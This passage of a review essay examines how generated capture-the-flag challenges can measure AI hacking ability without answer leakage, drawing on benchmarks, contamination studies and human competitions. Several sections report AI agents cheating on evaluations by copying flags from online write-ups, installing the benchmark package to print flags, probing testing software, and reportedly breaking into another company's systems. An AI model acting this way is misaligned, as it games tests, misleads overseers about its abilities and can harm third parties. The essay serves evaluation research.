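# Procedurally generated cyber challenges as tests of AI hacking ability

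## Why tests of AI hacking ability leak, and what a generated test is

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking exercise whose author builds a program or a small network with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. A player solves the challenge by submitting the flag, which a computer can check. Students and security professionals compete at these exercises, and researchers now also use them to test how well AI models can hack. Most of these tests use separate puzzles in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

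A language model by itself only writes text, so a tester has to connect it to a computer. An agent is a model acting through tools over many steps. The scaffold is the software, tools and budget around the model. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical loop. The model reads a memory that holds the task and the latest results, then writes a command. A Linux machine runs the command, and the output goes into the memory. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of rounds.

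A score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, and the scaffold's effect can be large. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that matching the two well made up to a 2.6-fold difference in contests where each side attacks and defends at once. A tight cap on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, may also cause a test to understate what a model can do. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recent models can make productive use of a 10- to 50-fold increase in token budget.

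### How solved challenges become a score

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the well-known fixed benchmarks. *InterCode* (2023) assembled it from 100 challenges on picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, and the score is the share of tasks solved. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 40 tasks solved by GPT-4. The score also depends on choices evaluators make. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out some tasks as unsolvable, which reduces the denominator. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) lets an agent that submits a wrong flag revise its approach and try again.

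Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, collected 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, gave each model five attempts at each, and scored the results by pass@5. In general, pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If a model succeeds at a challenge with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A challenge that the model solves one time in five thus has a 67% chance of counting as solved under pass@5, compared with 20% under pass@1.

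AI companies have widely adopted the third benchmark, Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from four competitions with professional-level challenges. An agent scores 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise. A tester can also split a task into smaller questions and give partial credit, so that four right answers out of five earn 0.8. The NYU challenges rate difficulty with points that their creators assigned by judgement, while Cybench uses a measurement called first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. First solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes without help from the smaller questions.

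Developers use cyber test results to decide how to release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this judgement on both automated benchmarks and expert assessments, and strengthened its safeguards in response. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. Test results also inform regulators. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) argues that decisions this important should rest only on a model's best-performing set-up. This seems right, since a poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model look harmless.

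CTF benchmarks are now less useful for measuring the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials, and OpenAI retired its internal CTF test because models had saturated it. The security company Irregular writes in *FrontierCyber* that a saturated test is still useful for comparing smaller models and detecting a loss of ability among them. However, it cannot measure the limits of the best models' ability.

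AI models went from an 11-minute ceiling on Cybench to a perfect score in less than two years. Much of that rise must be real skill, because Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in real software, but nobody can tell from the score how much of it is memory.

### How the answers get out

Contamination occurs when a model sees test material or its solutions, either in training or by looking them up during the test, and its score rises without a gain in the ability tested. Public challenges can easily end up in training data. Every Cybench task comes with a solution script to prove that the task is solvable, and every NYU challenge comes with a file that contains the true flag. The testing software hides that file from the model during the test, but it can't stop web crawlers from collecting it for training data. Cybench tries to limit contamination by using recent competitions.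 Nearly half of its tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the models it tested. This protection lasts only until the next generation of models, which will be trained on later data.

An AI agent needs only an internet connection to look up a challenge's solution. Internet access used to be standard in UK AISI's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Milner and colleagues describe a run on a Cybench web challenge in which the agent could not reach its target. It opened a write-up of the solution in the organisers' public code repository and read the flag there. Cutting off internet access helps only if the agent cannot get around the restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another AI company's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according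 to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Milner and colleagues reviewed the step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges and traced where each flag came from. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an attack that the agent had carried out, 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers accepted, and 16.2% had neither kind of support. In most of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it. Only 17 flags involved recall or lookup. In one of these cases, an agent failed to download the program it needed, remarked that the challenge was well known, and produced the flag anyway.

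Seventeen is a small number, but the method can only catch agents that recall an answer without working through the challenge. An agent that remembers a solution, runs it and collects the flag leaves much the same record as one that worked the solution out. Other evidence, such as agents' lower scores on live competition challenges in the CTFusion project, suggests a larger effect.

### Four things a model may have learned

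A model that solves a challenge may have learned the flag itself, the solution to that one challenge, a solution pattern that many similar challenges share, or a general skill. A simple cipher can illustrate the differences. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cybench challenge named Dynastic as its introductory example. Dynastic's program shifts the first letter of a message forward by 0 places in the alphabet, the second by 1, the third by 2, and so on, wrapping from Z to A. The solver receives the program and the scrambled text. If the flag were HARBOR, the scrambled text would be HBTESW, and shifting the letters back by 0, 1, 2 and so on would recover the flag.

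Now change one thing at a time.

| Version | Flag | What the program does | Scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | HARBOR | shifts by 0, 1, 2, … | HBTESW |
| New flag | MEADOW | shifts by 0, 1, 2, … | MFCGSB |
| New key | MEADOW | shifts by 7, 8, 9, … | TMJNZI |
| New template | MEADOW | writes two rows of three letters, reads down the columns | MDEOAW |

Changing the flag catches a model that has memorised the answer HARBOR, but not one that has memorised the solution script. That model can run the script on MFCGSB and get MEADOW. Changing the key makes the script fail too, because it then decodes TMJNZI as TLHKVD instead of MEADOW. Neither change catches a model that has learned the pattern, in which the shift grows by one with each letter from a starting value given in the program. Such a model will solve the challenge for all 26 possible starting values, so a thousand more instances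 would not expose it.

Only the new template makes the solver read a different program and work out how to reverse it, because no shift turns MDEOAW back into MEADOW. The test is meant to measure this general skill, which should work however the challenge is changed. But reading down the columns is a textbook cipher that probably appears many times in any current model's training data. A template has to be new to the model, and a tester who cannot inspect the training data can seldom be sure that it is.

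Benchmarks in use show the same layers of leakage. ExploitGym, one of the tests in OpenAI's system card, generates its flags dynamically so that a model can't have memorized them, and keeps the agent offline so that it can't look up answers. The model may still remember a solution from training. On one task in ExploitBench, a test that uses publicly known flaws in a browser component, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the specified flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, and built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

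The 3CB benchmark consists of 15 challenges that its developers wrote from scratch, four of which they keep private. Experts have to write each replacement challenge by hand, and once it leaks, it is like any other public challenge. A program that generates challenges can produce new ones with very little effort, but they are new only in the features that the program varies.

### Templates, radicals and incidentals

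A template is a challenge or question with slots that a program fills to make concrete versions, called instances. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, call a template an item model, and they call all the instances from one template, or from one original challenge, an item family. In the shift cipher, the slots are the flag and the starting value, so HBTESW, MFCGSB and TMJNZI belong to one family and MDEOAW belongs to another.

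A radical is a feature meant to change a question's difficulty, such as whether the solver receives the encryption program. An incidental is a surface feature meant to leave difficulty unchanged, such as the word chosen for the flag. Isomorphs are instances that look different but measure the same thing with the same difficulty. A generator that varies only incidentals should produce only isomorphs.

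Both definitions rest on what the designer intends, and the designer can be wrong. Suppose the solver gets only the scrambled text and knows that the shift grows by one, but not where it starts. Trying all 26 starting values gives 26 candidates, and the flag is the one English word among them. Now suppose the generator uses six random letters as the flag instead, as a designer worried about guessable words might well do. This change, which the designer considered incidental, makes an easy challenge nearly hopeless, because all 26 candidates look equally random and a solver with a single submission has to guess.

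### Three questions for a generated test

Scores from a test of hacking ability can be judged on their validity, calibration and resistance to memorisation. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Calibration means estimating the difficulty of questions on a common scale, so that testers can compare scores from different sets. Scores resist memorisation if exposure to old material does not raise them on new material.

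A test can resist leaks and still be a poor measure of hacking ability. If a generator invented a new cipher for every run, nobody could memorise its output, but a high score would still be weak evidence that a model can break into a company's network. Even within cybersecurity, performance on related tasks can differ widely. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success of about 70% on questions about security knowledge and 20 to 40% in multi-step contests of attack and defence. Leaks do damage validity, because a score that reflects prior exposure to the test cannot support a conclusion about skill, but preventing them does not widen the range of skills tested.

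Cybench has the opposite problem. Its solve times give a difficulty scale in human terms, but a task that took people 24 hours is no longer a 24-hour task for a model that has seen the solution. Even on an uncontaminated test, such a scale supports only a modest claim. For example, UK AISI reports a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the institute expects the model to complete 80% of the cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if it can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each and the tasks resemble those in the institute's narrow suite.

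Generated tests are harder to calibrate than fixed benchmarks. On a fixed benchmark, every model faces the same tasks, so a tester can rank two models without knowing how hard any task is. Suppose instead that two laboratories each test a model on 20 newly generated cipher challenges, and that 15 challenges in the first set include the encryption program but only 5 in the second do. A score of 80% on the first set and 60% on the second would not show which model is better, because the sets may differ in difficulty. The laboratories would need to know how hard each challenge is, which testers usually estimate by looking at who has solved it. Stanford AIMS Lab presents Cybench results in this way, as a grid of 8 models by 40 tasks. Eight models are few for estimating difficulty, and a newly generated challenge has no results, so the tester has to infer its difficulty from other challenges in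 its family.

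## Evidence of contamination: CTFusion and live competitions

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for signs of both kinds of contamination (recall from training and lookup during the test). They gave an existing agent a web search tool and ran it on old public challenges. They also entered agents in five live competitions with previously unpublished challenges and compared the solve rates with those on the old set.

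### Looking up answers during the test

The web search experiment used D-CIPHER, an agent in which one model plans the attack and delegates running the commands to other models. Lee and colleagues ran it on 180 of the NYU challenges, which date from 2017 to 2023, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had three attempts per challenge and about $3 of model use per attempt. On average, D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the challenges without web search and 24.07% with it.

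Human players routinely look up techniques, so a web search alone is not cheating. Lee and colleagues counted it as cheating when the agent relied on an existing solution to the challenge, and found 71 such cases in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a write-up it found. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

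Cheating could account for the whole gain from search. The percentages work out to 68 solves without search and 130 with it, out of 540 pairings of a model with a challenge. Search added 62 solves, fewer than the 71 cases of cheating, though some of those cases may have failed or involved challenges the agent would have solved honestly. The experiment is a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary tests, because the prompt required every plan to start with a web search and the example plan included an instruction to research "techniques and solutions".

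Lookups seem to be much rarer when nobody pushes the agent towards them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search past test logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by using a solution it found online. GPT-5 accounted for three of these cases and o3 for one, and CAISI found none among the other models. Agents also found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, which cutting internet access would not have prevented. CAISI treats lookup as a separate problem from contaminated training data, since lookup can affect a benchmark released after the model.

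These low rates count only successful cheating. Every model covered in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by searching for solutions or probing the testing software. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which keeps the cheating it catches out of the scores but takes time.

The audit by Milner and colleagues allows a rough split between recall and lookup. Human reviewers attributed nine of the 17 flags in the combined recall and lookup group to memory, which leaves eight for lookup. The challenges themselves exposed far more flags, 151 in all. Replacing a leaked benchmark doesn't fix this problem, because new challenges can have the same fault.

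### Several agents, one team account

The live part of CTFusion took place in July and August 2025, after the training cutoffs of all three models. Lee and colleagues tested six combinations, pairing each model with D-CIPHER and with EnIGMA, a single agent that has interactive debugging and terminal tools.

Entering six agents in a competition is awkward. If each has its own team account, the extra teams clutter the scoreboard and shift the human rankings. If they share an account, the competition site marks a challenge as solved once any agent solves it, so the others can't try it from scratch.

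CTFusion avoids this with a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agents and the competition site. Agents read the challenges and download files through a common interface, then send their flags to the proxy. The proxy forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the competition. After that, it checks the other agents' flags itself and reports the result only to the agent that submitted the flag. It also keeps a separate list of solved challenges for each agent, so agents can't see what the others have solved. The system fetches each file only once to reduce the load on the organisers' server.

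Human players therefore see one extra team. That team's public score combines the successes of all six agents, so it overstates what any one of them can do.

The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges on average and 6.3% of the live ones, with the same budget and three attempts each.

| Model | Agent | Old NYU challenges | Live challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.44% | 9.66% |
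| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.44% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.22% | 6.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.78% | 5.68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.22% | 5.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.56% | 5.11% |

The live percentages are based on small counts. They imply 176 challenges, of which the best combination solved 17 and three of the others solved 9 each. Each competition lasted only a few days, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat the runs often enough to give confidence intervals. The three models rank in the same order on both sets, but on the live set that order depends on a handful of solves.

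### Contamination or harder challenges?

The same gap would appear if the live challenges were harder. To check this, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives events based on participation, results and community votes. The old events have a mean weight of 31.64 and the live ones 39.64, which Lee and colleagues read as broadly comparable difficulty, with the live events somewhat harder.

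This check does little to support the case for contamination. By the only available measure, the live set is about 25% harder, as the rival explanation predicts. The weights also apply to whole events rather than single challenges. Two of the live events, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, have weights of 69 and 55, while the other three are close to 25. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations failed to earn a rank. At CubeCTF, one of the lower-weighted events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER came 90th out of 1,059 teams.

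The pattern across models does not settle the matter either. Every combination scored between 2 and 2.8 times as high on the old set. Harder live challenges would lower all the live scores, but contamination could also have raised all the old ones, because all three models were trained on data from after 2023.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test that holds difficulty fixed. They gave D-CIPHER the old challenges again, with an added instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment. GPT-4.1's solve rate fell from 14.44% to 9.44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.78% to 10.00%, a combined drop from 49 solves to 35 in 360 attempts. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to contamination, but the evidence for this is weak. The instruction cannot remove a memorized solution from a model, and it may also discourage use of the ordinary security knowledge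 that every solution needs. Chance alone would also produce a drop this large about one time in ten, if the two sets of runs are independent.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used a cleaner design to study programming problems. It took them from Codeforces and Project Euler, two long-running series that began before the training cutoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and continued after them. Problems that appeared more on the code-sharing site GitHub had higher pass rates, but only if they were released before the cutoff. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain why the link disappears at exactly that date. CTFusion lacks this control because it compares events by different organisers, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

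### Asking for the flag without the challenge

Withholding the challenge files is a more direct way to detect recall. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the description of a reverse-engineering challenge and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex model got none exactly right, but 25.9% and 18.5% of their answers, respectively, shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. This overlap is weak evidence of recall, since many flags spell out a phrase about the challenge that a model could partly guess.

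No model reproduced a flag exactly on 61 NYU challenges, and partial matches were at most 3.3%. They are newer than the models in CTFusion, so the NYU solutions had been public for longer when these models were released. Memory of the flags therefore probably explains little of CTFusion's gap. Memory of the solutions could still explain some of it, because a model that remembers how to attack a program may need access to the program to produce the flag.

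The picoCTF result fits an older paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, which concluded that models had probably seen part of the InterCode-CTF benchmark. An agent stuck on one task submitted flags from other tasks. When the developers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine tasks right. Seven of those took only one or two turns and may just have been easy, so the developers could not prove contamination.

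Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed challenges and paraphrased their descriptions, then reran each model on the ones it had solved before. On picoCTF, solve rates fell by at most 5 points. On the NYU challenges, Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate fell by 7.7 points under either change, while GPT-5's fell by 30 points after renaming and 25 after paraphrasing. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents rely on surface cues but solve most challenges by real analysis.

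The drops probably exaggerate that reliance. Because the test includes only challenges that the model solved the first time, the score starts at 100% and can only go down. A model that solves a challenge 80% of the time will fail one rerun in five even if the challenge is unchanged. This effect would also explain why the larger drops came on the NYU set, where the models recalled no flags. The three models had solved 82 to 93% of the picoCTF challenges but only 28 to 48% of the NYU ones, so their NYU successes were likely less reliable.

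### Live competitions as an alternative to generation

Newer agents do well on challenges they cannot have seen. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest competitions of 2025, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agent set-ups on 17 new challenges written by the organisers of a 24-hour university event. The best set-up scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

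A model can't have memorized the flag or specific solution of a live challenge, though it may still know the general pattern. Live challenges have practical drawbacks, but they are at least as good as generated ones at ruling out this kind of memorization, and their human authors can also come up with ideas that no template contains.

Running the best agent at the university event cost only $96.32, so the main constraint is finding people who can write good challenges. Tang and colleagues had support from a security firm. Testers can avoid writing challenges by joining someone else's competition, as Lee and colleagues did, but they must then accept its dates and challenges. With a generator, most of the work comes at the start, when its designers build and check the templates.

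Of the 192 online competitions that CTFtime listed between January and August 2025, Lee and colleagues could confirm only 45 that used CTFd, the hosting platform their system supports. Useful challenges may also become harder to find. The security company OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI now solves so many challenges that only very hard ones still distinguish between players.

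Some organisers now run contests specifically for agents. CSAW, the competition that supplied the NYU challenges, bars models trained on leaked flags from its *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* and requires a full log of each solution. Organisers can use the logs to check whether an agent looked up the answer, but the ban on contaminated models is harder to enforce.

A live test is also hard to repeat. Players publish write-ups once the event ends, so the challenges stay fresh for only a few days. Archived challenges can also break. Of the 210 NYU challenges that Lee and colleagues examined, 21 had missing files or depended on network resources that were no longer available. A tester with a generator can draw a new set of challenges for each new model, and can run the same model on several sets to see how much its score varies.

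Live competitions are least useful for comparing results from different dates. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that an agent called CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges (95%) at a 2025 event for humans and AI systems. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that CAI solved 20 of 62 (32%) at another live event, Cyber Apocalypse. This gap is larger than the one in CTFusion, and both sets of challenges were new. Scores at the easier event also separated the best agents poorly, because four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

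Organisers may widen these differences as they adapt to AI. Tang and colleagues advise them to add tasks that people can solve but agents handle poorly, such as those that require many steps in a web browser. If they do, a better model could score lower next year than a weaker one did this year. It is hard to correct for this change using human results, because human players use AI too. At the university event, teams handed more and more of the work to an AI assistant as the competition went on. Solve times from such an event reflect people and their AI tools together, so they are not comparable with the human times that Cybench uses.

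Generators offer more control over what changes between tests. For example, Honarvar and colleagues' tool rewrites an existing challenge while keeping its solution strategy the same. Two models tested a year apart could then face different instances of the same challenge, but the comparison would be fair only if those instances were equally hard.

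## Generated challenges for human players: picoCTF and AutoCTF

Organisers of human competitions faced the problem of unequal instances before AI testers did. picoCTF is an online competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for middle and high school students. Its practice site supplied the InterCode-CTF tasks, and researchers later used picoCTF challenges to test a model they had trained on generated ones. The 2014 competition lasted 12 days, with 9,738 eligible players in 3,185 teams and prizes of up to $6,000. In a contest that long, some players were sure to share flags.

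*Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers responded. For ten of the 66 challenges, a program made 100 instances, each with its own flag, and the site randomly assigned one to each team. A grading program accepted only the flag for the team's own instance. An early version of the system made a new instance whenever a team unlocked a challenge, but this overloaded the server.

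Teachers had long given neighbouring students different versions of an exam, and Khan Academy, an educational website, already used templates to produce practice problems. Generated challenges were still rare in hacking competitions, and Burket and colleagues knew of only one other event that used them.

### Templated and synthesized challenges

All ten challenges were "templated", to use Burket and colleagues' term. Some templates change only the flag, which keeps the difficulty the same for every team, while others also change details that the solution depends on, such as a cipher key. The picoCTF platform's documentation gives the example of a template that varies the size of a memory buffer, so that a solution to one instance fails on another.

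Synthesizing a challenge changes the underlying problem more substantially. One prototype generated programs that each required the player's input to satisfy a different set of conditions. The organisers left these challenges out of the 2014 competition because they found it harder to make the instances similar in difficulty. The competition therefore did not test the kind of generation most likely to defeat memorisation.

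Burket and colleagues also found synthesized challenges easier to write for beginners than for experts. picoCTF often tells players which attack to use, and the difficulty is in carrying it out. A good expert challenge usually depends on a rare weakness or a new twist that the player has to discover, and a second instance of the same twist is no longer a surprise. This is a problem for testing the strongest AI models, which already solve routine challenges.

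### What copied flags revealed

Teams submitted 127,412 flags to the ten generated challenges. Of these, 1,081 (0.84%) were wrong for the team's own instance but right for another team's, which Burket and colleagues treat as a sign of copying. Counting each team once per challenge leaves 530 cases, from 14% of all teams. In 68% of these cases, the team later solved its own instance.

| Challenge | Teams that solved it | Teams that tried a copied flag | Of these, teams that never solved it |
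|---|---|---|---|
| No Comment | 2,952 | 3 | 0 |
| Javascrypt | 1,719 | 124 | 31 |
| Substitution | 1,677 | 165 | 51 |
| ZOR | 554 | 36 | 22 |
| Repeated XOR | 182 | 56 | 42 |

Copying depended partly on how easy the flag was to pass on. The flags for No Comment were long strings of random characters, while those for Substitution were Disney song titles. Most of the copied flags that Burket and colleagues could trace came from another team at the same school. In some of these cases, students had joined a second team and innocently reused flags they had found themselves.

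Leaks would have distorted the results most on Repeated XOR, a hard challenge. A student asked for help with it on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the replies eventually included the flag. If every team had been given the same flag, the 42 teams that never solved the challenge would have scored anyway, raising the number of solves by 23%. Across all ten challenges, the increase would have been only 1%. This is a single case, but a leak could easily distort an AI benchmark in the same way, since a few hard tasks often separate the best models.

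These figures miss teams that copied a method instead of a flag. University courses that gave each student different flags had the same problem. *An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine* (Chothia and Novakovic, 2015) reports three cases in which the flags exposed possible copying. In a fourth case, two students submitted flags from their own machines but had copied their written explanations, which the flags alone would not have revealed.

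In *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022) personalised five of the eight tasks in a homework assignment for a course in the Czech Republic with 207 students. They found seven suspicious cases, but only three involved another student's answer. One of those was a harmless test entry, and in another a student said he had borrowed a classmate's laptop. The instructors also picked four students at random to demonstrate their solutions. One of them had got his answer by printing out a file, although the task was to intercept it in network traffic. His answer was correct and unique to him, but it didn't show the skill the task was meant to test. The same is true when an AI agent submits a flag that it found exposed.

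*pico-Boo!*, by Owens, Fulton and colleagues, reports that picoCTF still used per-team flags in 2018, when it had 27,221 participants. The hosting platform rCTF has a built-in option, described in *Flag providers*, that gives each team a random flag and records the use of another team's flag as cheating.

### Unequal and broken instances

Different instances can give some teams an unfair advantage, as happened with the ZOR challenge. Each team had to decrypt a message without knowing the key, which the generator picked from 256 possible values. One of those values, zero, leaves the message unchanged. The generator picked it for one of the 100 instances, so about one team in a hundred could read the flag straight from the message. Right submissions outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one on that instance, whereas wrong submissions outnumbered right ones by roughly ten to one on the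 others.

The designers had treated the key as incidental, but one of its values made the challenge trivial. The same fault could have affected picoCTF's Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, because its generator chose from all 26 possible shifts, including one that changes nothing. However, Burket and colleagues report a problem only with ZOR.

Another fault made it impossible to score on some instances. The grader for a challenge called Internet Inspection removed a final "t" or "d" from flags, so it rejected the right answer on about one instance in 13. The organisers had solved several instances by hand before the competition without noticing. A tester who tries five random instances has a 67% chance of missing a fault this rare. In an AI test, such a fault would be mistaken for a lack of ability.

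Burket and colleagues spotted the easy ZOR instance by comparing the ratio of wrong to right submissions across instances. This check can catch only large differences in difficulty. Only 554 teams solved ZOR, an average of five or six per instance. Even if all the instances were equally hard, the number of solves would vary by chance from about one to ten, so an instance twice as hard as the rest would not stand out. Teams could also guess as often as they liked, which makes the ratio less reliable.

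### AutoCTF

In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues (2017) wanted to make new challenges cheaply by reusing old programs. They estimated from a US government contract for 121 challenges that a handmade challenge costs about $15,000. Their tool, LAVA, inserts a memory bug into a working program, a flaw that lets certain inputs overwrite or reveal data they should not. Two instances of the same program can then have different weaknesses in different places, which changes the challenge much more than a new flag or key would.

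The developers wrote two small base programs: a server that stores and returns text (239 lines) and an interpreter for a simple programming language (364 lines). LAVA listed 25,937 possible bugs for the server and 10,856 for the interpreter. They made two versions of each program with LAVA and two more of each by hand, for a total of eight challenges.

LAVA saved less work than these numbers suggest. Generating and vetting a challenge took about an hour, while inserting a bug by hand took from tens of minutes to several hours. Either way, proving that a player could exploit the bug took several more hours. The developers did this for all but one challenge, which the winning team solved.

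Security clubs from four universities registered for the week-long event in May 2017. One dropped out, the other three each solved at least one challenge, and the winners solved four of the eight. Teams solved both generated and handmade challenges, which Hulin and colleagues take as a sign of "rough equivalence".

The trial shows that strong students can solve some generated challenges, but it is too small to show much about whether these are as hard as handmade ones. Three of the winners' four solves were versions of the interpreter. Two of its four versions were handmade and two were generated, so the team must have solved at least one of each. Knowing the exact split would not help much, because if all eight challenges were equally hard, four solves would still split three to one or four to zero about half the time.

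The schedule also makes the comparison harder, because the organisers released the handmade versions of the interpreter first and the generated ones last. By the time teams reached the generated bugs, they knew the program better but had less time left. They had a full week for the first version and only one day for the last. The handmade and generated bugs were also mostly of different types, so any difference in difficulty could come from the type of bug instead of how it was made.

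The event did show that experts can badly misjudge difficulty, as the challenges were harder than the organisers had expected. At New York University, 15 to 20 students took part on the first day, and all but two then dropped out. Much of the difficulty lay in exploiting the bugs. How hard that is depends partly on the compiled program's size and security protections, neither of which LAVA controlled. Hulin and colleagues hoped to run larger events to learn which features predict difficulty.

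Interviews with six players suggest that generation also changed what the challenges measured. One experienced player said that because the base programs were reused, players already understood the code and almost all the difficulty was in exploitation. Players also noticed that each LAVA bug checked for a specific four-byte value, which looked unnatural. To stop players from finding the real bug by comparing versions, the developers had added decoy bugs that crash the program but cannot be exploited, but most teams dismissed these easily. A player who learns to recognise a generator's habits can score well without getting better at finding natural bugs, and the same could be true of an AI model.

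### Practice across generated competitions

*Automatic Challenge Generation for Teaching Computer Security* (de la Rocha Ladeira and Obelheiro, 2019), a Brazilian classroom study, has more data on how players perform. The study gave 30 students two competitions of six generated problems each. Each problem used one or two of eight basic techniques, such as decoding text or extracting a message hidden in an image. Each student received different files and flags, and nobody submitted another student's flag.

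In the first competition, 93% of the students recovered a flag from a compiled Python program. Only 40% solved the hardest problem, which combined a search through a website's files with a message hidden in an image. Problems that combined two techniques were generally harder, but the number of techniques didn't reliably predict difficulty. In the second competition, for example, all 14 students in one group solved a problem that combined a Caesar cipher with a hidden comment on a web page.

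That group had received new instances of the same six problems as before, while the other 16 students received new combinations of the same techniques. Students still benefited from practice despite the new flags and files. Overall, scores rose significantly from the first competition to the second, and the average time among students who solved everything fell from 56 to 45 minutes.

The two groups' scores in the second competition did not differ significantly (p = 0.54). But 18 of the 30 students got full marks, so the scores could not reflect any differences among them, and the two groups' problems may not have been equally hard. De la Rocha Ladeira and Obelheiro call the comparison inconclusive.

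They had given all the students in the first competition the same techniques for fairness, and they criticise a more ambitious generator on the same grounds. *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that can randomly choose the services and weaknesses of entire virtual machines, so one player may get a machine that suits their knowledge while another gets one that doesn't. Schreuders and colleagues used SecGen for a British event with 59 students. Of the 21 who answered a survey, two-thirds rated the difficulty as neither too easy nor too hard. This is encouraging for the event as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether two generated machines are equally hard.

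### How many players each instance needs

None of these studies properly measured whether instances of the same template were equally hard, a question that researchers in educational testing have studied formally. Vykopal and colleagues leave it to future work. In the Brazilian competitions, each instance had only one player, so a failure could be due to either a hard instance or a weak student.

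picoCTF's shared pool makes a comparison possible in principle, but with 3,185 teams and 100 instances, only about 32 teams received each one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between solve rates of 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need nearly 400 teams per instance. A pool of ten instances would have come close, with about 320 teams each. But any two teams would then have had a 10% chance of sharing a flag, instead of 1%.

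People who test AI models can avoid this trade-off by running the same model many times on each instance. This measures how hard each instance is for that model, but different instances may be hard for another model.

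## Generated questions in educational tests: how often variants are equivalent

Educational testers also have to stop answers from spreading, and they have studied unequal variants far more closely than organisers of hacking competitions have. Many large exams are now adaptive, meaning a computer picks each question based on how the test-taker has done so far. These exams reuse questions constantly, so they need a large supply. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite estimates that a 40-question adaptive test offered twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, at $1,500 to $2,500 each, or $3 million to $5 million in total. Automatic item generation, in which a program makes questions from templates, could cut this cost.

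### From a parent question to a template

Designers usually start from an existing question that has worked well, called a parent. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) took its parents from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. In one parent, each centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres. The test-taker must say which is greater: 60 centimetres, or the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometres apart.

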